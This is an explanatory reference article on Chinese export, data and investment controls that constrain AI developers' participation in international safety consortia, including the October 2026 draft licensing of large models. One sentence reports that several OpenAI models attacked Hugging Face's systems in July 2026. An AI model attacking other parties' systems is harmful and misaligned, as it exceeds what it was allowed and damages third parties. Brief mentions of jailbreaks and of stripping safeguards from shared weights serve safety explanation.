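# Chinese state restrictions on AI firms' and researchers' foreign collaboration

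## What a safety consortium asks of its members, and which Chinese bodies must consent

China uses several separate permissions to control what its artificial intelligence (AI) companies and researchers may share with foreigners. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) licenses exports of certain technologies. Other bodies review some data before it leaves the country, collect reports of software flaws, issue passports and examine cross-border investment. These controls also apply to many other industries, and no single office in Beijing runs all of them.

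China's restrictions on foreign collaboration affect AI safety because part of that work depends on rival companies sharing information. A safety consortium is a standing body through which AI developers share safety research, test results, incident reports or resources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023, is one example, and all its members are American. If they voted to admit a Chinese developer, what approval would it still need from its own government? Western governments also have barriers. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

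### What the Frontier Model Forum asks

The Frontier Model Forum's six member firms are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). The members fund the Forum through fees and have representatives on its operating board, according to its *Our mission*. The Forum concentrates on large risks to public safety, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

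According to its *Membership* page in September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum asked applicants for evidence that they could develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Applicants also needed a safety record, which meant publicly acknowledging that such models pose risks to public safety and society, publishing their guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, supporting outside evaluations and independent research, and showing that their internal safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. They had to commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and to helping fund its safety work for at least three years.

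The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria do not mention nationality. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer that trails the leaders by less than a year can qualify. Transformer described Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as still behind the American frontier in July 2026 but a sign that China might be catching up, so a strong Chinese laboratory could plausibly pass this test.

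Most of the entry conditions concern what a company does at home, and a Chinese firm needs no export licence to adopt a safety policy. The obligations of membership may require a licence, because they involve sending something out of China.

All the member firms have signed an agreement on what they may tell each other, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* made public in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page sorts the material under three headings:

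- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in the models themselves, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and members may share what they know about likely attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example help with biological weapons or with offensive hacking.

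By February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The exchange is confidential, and its legal arrangements protect the firms' intellectual property and keep them within antitrust law. The Forum also planned a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, so firms may be able to take part without joining.

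All of this sharing is voluntary. A Chinese member could attend and withhold whatever its government would not release, though the other firms would have little reason to keep sharing information with a member that gave none in return. Its government would also want to know where the information it did share might go next. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described how a developer may brief a government agency on a novel capability, an emerging threat or early findings from its own testing. The document concerns a company's own findings, and the Forum promises confidentiality. Even so, officials in Beijing could reasonably suspect that part of what a Chinese member told six American companies would reach Washington.

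### Five contributions and the authorities that control them

Judging by the Forum's conditions and exchanges, a consortium member may have to contribute five things: people for workshops, technical knowledge, data and test records, reports of flaws and incidents, and money. Technical knowledge at the Forum means safety protocols and methods. In a closer partnership it could extend to model weights, the numbers learned in training, which let whoever holds them run and alter the model. The Forum charges a fee, while a consortium that wanted to buy computing power together might ask its members to take shares in a joint entity.

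A different part of the Chinese state has the main say over each of these.

| Contribution | At the Frontier Model Forum | Main Chinese authority | What the authority controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Workshops and activities | National Immigration Administration | Passports and exit from the country |
| Technical knowledge, up to model weights | Safety protocols and methods | MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology | Technology exports |
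| Data and test records | Jailbreak collections, evaluation datasets | Cyberspace Administration of China | Transfers of certain data abroad |
| Reports of flaws and incidents | Vulnerabilities and threats | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handling and reporting of software flaws |
| Money or a share in a joint entity | Fees for at least three years | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Chinese investment abroad; security review of foreign investment in China |

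MOFCOM and the science ministry use the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which dates from 2001. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the core question for AI models is whether restricted technology leaves China, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

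The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, runs the security assessment that certain data must pass before leaving China. The NDRC, the state's planning commission, is concerned with investment, so a plain membership fee is less likely to interest it than a stake in a foreign company. The immigration administration handles passports and border checks, but press reports also describe a separate travel approval that named people must obtain before going abroad.

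One contribution can easily need two permissions. A researcher taking test results to a workshop abroad has to be free to leave China, and the results may need a security assessment. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, describes a less obvious case, in which a company trains a model in China on sensitive data and delivers only the weights to a foreign customer. The law firm treats exporting data and exporting model technology as separate questions, so under proposed additions to the Catalogue the weights might still need an export licence even though the training data stay in China.

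Joint entities raise the same difficulty. Since 16 October 2026, exporters have had to register exports of the technologies in the draft Catalogue revision in advance (interim registration). According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), this duty also applies when a foreign entity gains ownership or actual control of technology in China. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) advises companies to review minority investments with this in mind. A developer that paid for its share with technology instead of cash could therefore have to deal with MOFCOM as well as the NDRC.

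Unlike the other contributions, incident reports are something the state wants for itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* distinguishes sharing among companies from incident reporting, which typically goes one way, from industry to an authority, within a fixed period after the event. A Chinese member could owe its own ministry a report on the same flaw it wanted to discuss with the other members.

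### Weights and protected data

Weights are the most sensitive item on the list because a developer cannot take them back once it has shared them. Anyone with a copy, whether a safety tester or an attacker, can study the model without the developer's help and train it further, including to remove its safeguards.

Some Chinese developers nevertheless release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026) distinguishes these from open-source models, whose makers also disclose the software and the development process so that others can reproduce the work. After several of OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions, according to a statement by Nvidia that The National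 quoted. GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, so Hugging Face could use it without the two companies belonging to the same consortium. However, downloading a model does not provide incident reports or access to models that the developer has yet to release.

Chinese law protects data according to the harm a leak could do. Important data is data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, and it needs a security assessment before export. Article 21 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), which took effect on 1 September 2021, establishes core data as the most protected class. According to the law firm CMS, core data is data related to national security, the lifelines of the national economy, people's key livelihood and major public interests.

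These phrases are broad, and a company cannot always tell whether they cover a given file. When the more detailed rules were still drafts, CMS expected national, regional and sectoral catalogues to clarify this, and it mentioned finance, electricity and nuclear facilities among the industries that may hold important data. Ordinary benchmark scores are unlikely to qualify, but a log of how a model found weaknesses in a power grid's software might well. The National People's Congress also requires those who process important data to identify the people responsible for its security, so the company has to take the question seriously in any case.

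### The order of Chinese rules

The permissions in the table rest on rules of unequal rank. The National People's Congress (China's legislature) and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council (the cabinet) issues administrative regulations, often to implement a law, under an order signed by the Premier. Ministries and similar bodies issue rules or measures for their own fields. Under Article 99 of the National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), laws outrank administrative regulations, which outrank ministry rules. The state must publish all three in an official gazette and online.

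Rules from different ministries have equal authority, and each applies within its own ministry's field. A developer that needs several permissions therefore cannot rely on a MOFCOM licence against the Cyberspace Administration. If two ministries' rules conflict, the State Council decides which one applies. The National People's Congress also forbids ministries to add to the obligations of citizens or companies without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. MOFCOM accordingly cites higher authority when it acts. Akin notes, for example, that the Catalogue rests on the Foreign Trade Law and on a State Council regulation about technology trade.

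On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which contains both a non-binding draft and an interim registration requirement that took effect that day. The draft proposes 40 additions to the Catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described these as a proposal on 3 December. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies against treating the proposed bans as law and against overlooking the registration requirement.

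The Legislation Law does not govern the many official documents that rank below ministry rules, which lawyers call "red-headed" documents after their letterhead. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley, in *China's Central Government Seeks to Rein in Regulatory Documents* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), reported a conservative estimate that they number in the millions and explained that they are still treated as generally binding. In 2018, the State Council tried to limit their use. It told agencies not to create new licensing requirements through them without legal authority, and it required significant ones to be published before they could be enforced.

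Unpublished instructions, such as internal notices or telephone calls from officials to a company's managers, have no place in this order. On a strict reading of the 2018 requirements, a company could disregard an unpublished document meant to create a new licence. But this would be risky for a company that depends on the same officials for its next permission.

Courts do little to bring such instructions to light. According to The Regulatory Review, a Chinese court can examine a regulatory document only when someone challenges a particular government action that relied on it. An engineer who cancels a trip after an informal instruction from an employer may have no official decision to challenge. Requests for government information also meet obstacles. *Circumventing Transparency* (2018), a law journal article on disclosure exemptions with no basis in statute, points to gaps in the formal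 hierarchy of law and to courts' failure to control invalid norms.

The remaining evidence is testimony from people who have seen or heard an instruction and describe it to a journalist, usually anonymously. Several independent accounts that agree deserve more weight than a single one, but even these may not establish who gave the order, how many people it covers or whether it still applies. Most of what outsiders know about travel approval for AI staff comes from such reports.

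## The technology export catalogue and the AI items added in 2020

Technology export licensing is the best documented of these permissions, because the rules, the application form and the list of controlled technologies are public. MOFCOM and the science ministry added five AI technologies to the Catalogue on 28 August 2020. By then the US government had ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business, and that sale became the best-known test of the new entries.

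### Free, restricted and prohibited technology

The State Council's *Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export* (2020) set out the basic rules. They first took effect on 1 January 2002, just after China joined the World Trade Organization and accepted open trade as the general rule. According to CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that follows export controls, the Catalogue listed the technologies that China wanted to exempt from that rule, and at first these were civilian ones with no bearing on security. It still covers silkworm breeding and the making of Xuan paper, which calligraphers use.

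Under the Regulations, a company may freely export a technology unless a law or a State Council regulation provides otherwise. The company signs a contract and registers it with the commerce authorities, which have three working days to issue a certificate. The contract is valid even without registration, but the company needs the certificate for foreign exchange, banking, tax and customs. Only restricted technology needs an export licence.

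Jing, Li and colleagues of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons wrote in 2020 that companies can usually treat a technology missing from the Catalogue as free to export. Companies in doubt can ask their local commerce department. The Catalogue gives the ministries' reasons for listing a technology, which include national security, public morality, human health, the environment and treaty obligations. The reasons for a ban and for a licence requirement are the same in the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), so they are little help in predicting which of the two a new technology will face.

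The Regulations define technology export as the transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technological cooperation. This includes patent sales, patent licences, the transfer of technical secrets and technical services. A developer can therefore export a technology without selling it. As Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out, a company that licenses model weights to a foreign customer may have exported technology even if it keeps all the intellectual property. A company may also export technology by moving a model to its own servers abroad.

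It is less clear whether the definition applies when no business deal is involved. Jing and colleagues read it as covering only economic activity, so explaining a technology to a foreign individual outside any transaction would not count. The law firm Steptoe wrote in 2020 that MOFCOM had interpreted the definition to include every means of transfer. Steptoe considered it an open question whether the Catalogue applied to technology that a foreigner receives inside China. Joint research under a consortium's membership agreement looks like technological cooperation even if nobody pays for it, but a conversation at a workshop is harder to classify.

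### How to apply for a licence

MOFCOM handed the licensing of restricted technology to the provinces in 2007, according to Jing and colleagues. The two ministries' *Measures for the Administration of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2009) set out the procedure, and Guangdong's guide for applicants describes how the province carries it out.

1. The exporter applies to the commerce department of its province. The application form asks who owns the company and, for a joint venture, whether the Chinese or the foreign side controls it. If the technology is a state secret, the exporter must first pass a separate secrecy review.
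2. The commerce department and the provincial science department have 30 working days to approve or refuse. In Guangdong the first five go to passing on the papers, the next 15 to a technical review by experts and the last 10 to a trade review.
3. If they approve, the exporter receives a letter of intent, which is valid for three years.
4. The exporter negotiates with the foreign party and signs a contract. If it has no contract by the time the letter expires, it must start again.
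5. The exporter submits the letter, a copy of the contract, a list of the technical documents it will send and proof of both parties' legal status. The department checks that the contract is genuine and decides within 15 working days. The contract takes effect on the day the department issues the licence.

The statutory limits add up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks, excluding the negotiation and any corrections to the papers. Guangdong charges no fee.

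The Regulations allow an applicant to hold substantive talks only once it has the letter of intent. The Measures forbid any organisation or individual without the letter from holding such talks or making legally binding commitments about the export. Neither text defines "substantive". A first meeting presumably does not count, but a discussion of which files a partner will receive, and on what terms, probably does. A Chinese developer would therefore have to approach its provincial government before it could agree with the other members on what restricted technology to contribute.

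The criteria for approval are mostly commercial. In the trade review, officials ask whether the export fits China's trade and industrial policy, promotes exports and economic development, and is consistent with China's international commitments. In the technical review, they first consider national security, then whether the export fits science and industrial policy and will lead to sales of Chinese equipment and high-technology products. Free sharing of safety research would do poorly on the commercial criteria, so an applicant would have to rely on science policy and any commitments China has made to international cooperation.

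The procedure was evidently written for a single sale. An exporter that wants to change the technology it sends must go through licensing again under the Measures, but members of a consortium would expect to exchange new material every few weeks. The developer must also give officials a copy of the contract, which may contain the other members' confidential terms. The Regulations require officials to keep business secrets, but a Western company might not trust them to do so.

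Some of the usual checks would not catch a breach. Jing and colleagues explain that customs officers can stop a disk or chip containing restricted technology if the sender cannot show a licence. But weights sent over the internet do not pass through customs, and if the exchange is free, no bank will ask for a certificate. In such cases, compliance depends largely on how the developer classifies its own work.

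Under the Regulations, a company that exports prohibited technology, or restricted technology without a licence, can be prosecuted for smuggling, illegal business operations or leaking state secrets. In less serious cases, MOFCOM can confiscate the illegal gains, fine the company one to five times their value and revoke its permission to trade abroad. The fine for exceeding the terms of a licence is one to three times the gains. A company can challenge a licence refusal or a penalty by requesting administrative reconsideration or suing.

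### Dual-use export control is a separate system

China controls technologies with both civilian and military uses under its Export Control Law. The State Council's regulations on dual-use items took effect on 1 December 2024, according to CISTEC's *中国両用品目輸出管理条例に関する国務院プレスリリース及び商務部談話（QA 形式）* (2024), a translation of the official announcements. CISTEC reported in 2025 that a single control list issued with the regulations replaced the older lists for nuclear, missile, biological and chemical items.

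MOFCOM administers both the Catalogue and the dual-use export controls, but it reviews different things under each. Jing and colleagues compared the Catalogue with the Export Control Law when the law was still a draft. Dual-use applicants usually had to state who would use the item and for what purpose, whereas under the Catalogue officials approve the export before negotiations and then check the contract. The draft law also covered technology supplied to foreign organisations and individuals without a commercial transaction. In September 2025 MOFCOM proposed treating a dual-use export as unlicensed if important details, such as the destination or end user, differ from those on the licence, according to CISTEC. A consortium would find that rule hard to follow, because a result sent to one member may soon reach all of them.

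The Measures exclude nuclear, missile and other dual-use technologies from Catalogue licensing, but the boundary can be unclear. Jing and colleagues gave the example of a nuclear reactor design that might come under both the Catalogue and the separate controls on those technologies. Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons could raise a similar problem if they contain controlled biological technology.

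### The five AI entries

Announcement No. 38 of 28 August 2020 was the first revision of the Catalogue in 12 years and took effect the same day. It changed 53 items. According to Jing and colleagues, the ministries removed four prohibited and five restricted technologies, revised 21 existing items and added 23 to the restricted list. Steptoe counted 150 items before the revision, so there were 164 after it.

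In 2020, the ministries added the five AI technologies to an existing restricted item, "information processing technology", as control points 17 to 21. Control points define exactly what each item in the Catalogue restricts. The English text is in CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* (2020). The ministries rewrote the item in December 2023, and the July 2025 revision did not change it.

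| Entry | What it covered in 2020 | Since December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech synthesis | Designing, recording and tagging speech collections; analysing features of speech and text | Only technology specialised for Chinese and ethnic minority languages |
| AI interactive interfaces | Speech recognition, microphone arrays, voice activation, "interactive understanding" | Only technology specialised for Chinese and ethnic minority languages |
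| Speech evaluation | Automatic scoring of reading aloud and speaking; finding pronunciation errors | Removed |
| Intelligent grading | Reading printed and handwritten text from scans and photographs; marking Chinese and English exams | Only technology specialised for Chinese and ethnic minority languages |
| Personalised recommendation | Recommendation "based on data analysis", with no further detail | Kept, with a list of techniques |

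Chinese companies were already using most of these technologies in products they sold, such as voice assistants, language-learning apps and software that marks homework. Recommendation is the broadest entry and the most relevant to TikTok, whose feed selects videos based on what each user has watched.

The five entries added in 2020 leave out general language models. None mentions model weights, training methods or training compute, and none covers safety evaluations. The phrase "interactive understanding" could be stretched to cover a chatbot, but in 2020 it was listed with microphones and voice activation, which suggests devices that people talk to. Another control point in the same item restricts technology for translating from Chinese above a certain quality score. A general model can also translate, so a cautious lawyer might ask whether the restriction applies, although translation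 is only one of the model's functions. The two ministries evidently saw a gap, since their October 2026 draft proposes separate entries for large models.

Other items added in 2020 may matter more to a safety consortium. According to CSET's translation, the restricted list includes technology for discovering software vulnerabilities, writing and injecting malicious code, tracing cyberattacks, and producing threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). These restrictions are already in force and do not depend on the 2026 draft. A Chinese developer could therefore already need a licence to give foreign partners an AI tool for finding software flaws. It is less likely to need one to report a single flaw, because the entry restricts the technology for finding flaws.

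### TikTok as the test case

The US government had ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American operations after reviewing the company's purchase of another video app, musical.ly. ByteDance was talking to several American companies about a sale when the revised Catalogue appeared. The next day the state news agency Xinhua published comments by Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. He said that two of the new entries, interactive interfaces and personalised recommendation, might involve ByteDance's technology, as CSET noted.

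Cui advised ByteDance to study the revised Catalogue and consider whether to "suspend the substantive negotiation of related transactions", in the translation Steptoe quoted. This wording closely follows the licensing rules, which require a letter of intent before substantive talks about transferring restricted technology. If TikTok's recommendation system was now restricted, ByteDance needed that letter, and it was already well into talks with buyers. The revision took effect on publication, so ByteDance had no time to finish a deal under the old rules.

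Cui had no authority over the sale, and the ministries' announcement named no company. The translator at CSET thought Cui's appearance in Xinhua showed that the leadership was moving towards blocking the sale, but that using an academic left it free to change its mind. Steptoe cited press reports that officials had told ByteDance in preliminary talks to submit any deal for approval. ByteDance said it would comply with the Catalogue, and in September 2020 said it had applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau for a licence. The forced sale of 2020 never went through.

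The question returned in 2024, when the US Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. In September 2025 Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration, announced that the two governments had agreed on a framework that included licensing the algorithm. He said China would review the technology export involved according to law. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over TikTok's American user data and recommendation system, and said it would retrain the algorithm on that data.

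Licensing the algorithm instead of selling it let ByteDance keep ownership, but the Catalogue still applied, because the Regulations also treat licensing technology for use abroad as an export. The case shows that Beijing can allow even a politically sensitive technology to leave China on terms it accepts. However, approval took five years and was part of a negotiation between the two governments. A safety consortium whose work attracted the same attention could not count on the nine weeks in the official timetable.

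Beijing can also stop a deal through a security review. A review led by the NDRC reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that had moved to Singapore, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### Were the 2020 entries aimed at TikTok?

According to Jing and colleagues, an official from MOFCOM's service trade department said that China's technology had developed rapidly since the last revision and that the Catalogue needed to keep up. He also said that the ministry would shorten the list further.

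Much of the record supports this account. The law firm White & Case reported that the revision was based on a draft the ministries had released for public comment in 2018, two years before Washington ordered TikTok's sale. Most of the 53 changes had nothing to do with apps, and some removed controls, such as those on a chicken vaccine and caffeine production. Three of the five AI entries also have no obvious connection with TikTok, including one that covers software for marking exams. The ministry also kept its promise to shorten the Catalogue, though only in 2023.

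The main evidence for a connection to TikTok is the timing. The ministries published the changes two years after the consultation, in the middle of the negotiations over TikTok, and a state news agency explained their relevance to ByteDance within a day. In the 2020 text, the recommendation entry is also a single line, while the other four entries each list techniques in brackets. This is consistent with a late addition, though it is weak evidence on its own. Later press reports often present the connection as settled. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), for example, says that Beijing added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. That order of events is correct, but it does not establish the motive.

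In September 2020, CISTEC described both the expanded Catalogue and the list of "unreliable" foreign entities that China introduced three weeks later as responses to American sanctions on Chinese companies in general. On this view, Beijing wanted a tool it could use in several disputes, including the one over TikTok.

These accounts are compatible. Most likely, the ministries had been preparing a general revision for years, and the dispute over TikTok determined when they published it and possibly whether it included recommendation systems. The 2018 draft would help settle the second point, because the case that the entry targeted TikTok is much weaker if the draft already included recommendation systems.

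Either way, the ministries can restrict a technology overnight, even while a consortium is negotiating over it, and they need not name the company they have in mind. A foreign partner therefore could not assume that a technology that was unrestricted when talks began would remain so.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2025

The ministries published a full new Catalogue on 21 December 2023 and repealed Announcement No. 38 the same day. They removed 34 items, added four and revised 37, leaving 24 prohibited and 110 restricted technologies, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalogue of technologies subject to export bans, restrictions* (2023). KPMG noted that the only new ban concerned human cell cloning and gene editing.

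For AI companies, this was mostly a relaxation. An English speech synthesiser, for example, no longer needed a licence under the speech entry. The law firm Han Kun considered the changes good for internet and AI companies expanding abroad. It also noted that the ministries had narrowed or clarified some of the new high-technology entries in their 2022 draft after industry comments. Companies can therefore influence a draft, which is relevant to the 2026 proposals.

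The recommendation entry was the exception, because the 2023 text lists techniques for learning users' preferences, sensing them in real time and matching them with content, as well as the large-scale computing that supports this. The TikTok dispute was still unresolved, and this wording describes a system like TikTok's much more closely than the single line of 2020 did, although greater detail can narrow an entry as well as strengthen it.

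The revision of 15 July 2025 did not change the AI items. According to Announcement No. 28, the ministries added technology for making battery cathodes, changed the controls on lithium and gallium processing, and removed three items on building technology. The revised Catalogue has 132 items. The choice of battery materials fits ChinaTalk's view that the Catalogue had in recent years become a list of technologies where China's dominance of world production gives it leverage.

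MOFCOM has also described the later revisions as routine. It called the 2023 revision a regular adjustment, according to Han Kun, and told Xinhua in October 2026 that its proposed controls on large models were part of the normal management of technology trade. The ministry uses such terms for both relaxations and new restrictions, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing intends.

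## The October 2026 proposal to license exports of large models

The October 2026 draft would bring model weights into the Catalogue for the first time. The annex to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, lists 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries propose to prohibit exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the AI technologies.

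The public had until 15 November to comment on the choice of technologies, the numerical thresholds and the planned exemptions. In a question-and-answer text reprinted by the news site ITHome (2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ministries had heard the views of major companies before publishing the draft. The ministries narrowed some entries after their 2022 consultation, so the thresholds may still change.

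The additions were still a draft in early December. The last revision took a little over six months, from a draft of 2 January 2025 to the final text of 15 July (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, 2025). The 2018 draft took two years to finalize. If the ministries move as fast as they did in 2025, the new Catalogue will appear around the end of April 2027.

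### The tests for large models

A large model could come under the draft by meeting either of two tests, one on its training data and the other on its size and standing.

| Test | Threshold | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Core data | The model provides services after training on China's core data | Export prohibited |
| Important data | The model provides services after training on China's important data, with two exceptions | Licence |
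| Training compute | At least 10^26 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) | Licence for the model's core technology |
| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) | Licence for the model's core technology |
| Rank | Global top 10 in certain public evaluations at the time of export | Licence for the model's core technology |

Jincheng Tongda & Neal set out the two exceptions to the important-data test. The first applies if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and did not substantially improve research and development capability in the relevant field's core technologies, the developer took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its output. The second covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources.

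If officials measure the share in tokens (words or fragments of words), the 0.1% limit for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens is 30 billion, or about 300,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. A developer could therefore use a large archive from a bank or a power company and stay below the limit. The third condition may be harder to meet, because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data and a developer cannot easily prove that its model never will. Text from the open web should mostly fall under the second exception, so the important-data test matters mainly to developers that train on material from government bodies or industry.

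Both data tests refer to models that "provide services" after training. Read literally, they exclude a model its developer has never offered to users, but it could still need a licence because of its compute, size or rank.

The compute, size and rank tests apply to a model's core technology, which includes its weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), underlying source code, architecture design, and techniques for training more efficiently and running the finished model faster. A company that sends a partner only one of these may still need a licence.

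Jincheng Tongda & Neal, Akin and The National Law Review all present the data and size tests as separate. This is the more credible reading, since all three analyse the draft entry by entry. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times instead describes models that were trained on important data and also have at least 2 trillion parameters, which suggests that a model must meet both conditions. On that reading, a very large model trained only on public text could be exported without a licence unless it ranked in the top 10.

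#### Compute, size and rank

ChinaTalk (2026) traces the compute threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and notes that California's SB 53 uses the same number. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the threshold, and the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites.

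ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models already above the threshold of 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had none, but all four had models near or above 1 trillion parameters and could cross the threshold with their next releases. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. A developer could avoid the size test by designing a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

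The rank test is the vaguest. The draft refers to evaluations by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and by large industrial platforms, as ChinaTalk explains, but the ministries name none of them. A model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, the number of calls it receives worldwide, training efficiency or safety performance. Rankings often differ, and a cheap, popular model could enter the top 10 for usage without being especially capable.

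Because the proposal counts safety performance, a developer whose model ranked among the ten safest in a public evaluation could need a licence to give its weights to a safety consortium, even if the model were small and trained on little compute. The rank that counts is the one at the time of export, so a developer that starts talks with a partner in March cannot know whether its model will still be in the top ten when it delivers the weights in June. Yet it would need to know before the talks began, in order to apply for a letter of intent.

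### A worked example with 2.4 trillion parameters

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B shows why a model can fall below the compute threshold and still exceed the size threshold. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its network is divided into many sections, or experts, and only a few of them process each token. As its name indicates, the model has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion of them, about 4%, at a time.

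A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Two of them produce the model's prediction, and the other four calculate how to correct the parameters afterwards. If the developer trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption made for this example, the total is:

6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations

This is 17% of the threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach the threshold, the developer would need to train on about 175 trillion tokens or add a later stage of training, such as reinforcement learning, that used nearly five times as much compute as the first. A model of the same total size that used all its parameters for every token would take about 4.3 × 10^26 operations to train, more than four times the threshold.

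ChinaTalk notes that laboratories short of compute often choose the mixture-of-experts design, and that judging such models by training compute makes them look weaker than they are. This is probably why the ministries included the size test. The model in the example has 2.4 trillion parameters, which is above the test's threshold, so its core technology would need a licence unless an exemption applied.

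Suppose the developer has published the finished weights and a paper about the architecture but withheld everything else. A foreign safety researcher might ask for any of the following.

| Material | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Finished weights that anyone can already download | Outside the controls, because they are public |
| Architecture as the paper describes it | Outside the controls, because it is public |
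| Unpublished checkpoints from earlier in training | Licence, if they count as "key" checkpoints |
| Unpublished training code | Licence, as source code or training technology |
| Weights of an unpublished version with different safety training | Probably a licence, because these weights are new |
| Answers from the model on servers in China | Outside the large-model controls |
| Scores from a safety test | Not core technology, though data rules may apply |

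Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out when a dangerous ability or habit first appeared in training, which they cannot learn from the finished weights alone. A foreign researcher can study the finished version of this model without asking anyone in China, but joint work on how its behaviour developed would probably require a licence. Neither the law firms nor ChinaTalk reports a definition of a "key" checkpoint.

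### Agents, clusters and cybersecurity tools

An AI agent plans and carries out tasks using software tools. According to Akin, the ministries would require licences to export technology that lets agents plan tasks, work together, use tools and make strategic decisions, if it meets certain performance thresholds. The National Law Review explains that they would ban exports of agents above those thresholds that are meant specifically or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A company might therefore get a licence to export a capable general-purpose agent, but it could not export a version made for a power grid operator.

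The draft covers computing-cluster technology that connects more than 10,000 AI accelerator cards, divides work among them and keeps the system running when parts fail. A consortium that pooled computing power could need this knowledge from a Chinese member. The ministries also propose licences for designing AI chips with 14-nanometre or more advanced technology and for some memory chips.

The cybersecurity entries come closest to ordinary safety work. Exporting AI technology for discovering vulnerabilities would require a licence if the technology met certain benchmarks. The Catalogue already restricts vulnerability-discovery technology, so the new entry mainly clarifies how that control applies to AI. The ministries would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code, modifying it and helping it evade detection, if the technology met the thresholds and could attack critical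 infrastructure, defence or core government systems. An automated attack system that a developer built to test a model might count as this technology, but a test result showing that the model can write such code would not.

The draft would also require a licence to export systems that detect AI-generated images, video or sound with at least 98% accuracy and recall (the share of fakes they catch). The threshold for a ban is 95%, but the ban would cover only systems used specifically or mainly to protect China's network data from cross-border risks. Developers in different countries share an interest in detecting fakes, so this control may be awkward for an international consortium.

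### What would stay outside the controls

The ministries propose to exempt AI technology already in the public domain, for example through an open-source release or an academic paper. According to Akin, this exemption applies to every AI entry, including prohibited ones. The National Law Review points out that it does not cover a first release, because the technology is not yet public. A developer that wanted to publish the weights of a new 3-trillion-parameter model would have to use the proposed automatic licence for open-source releases.

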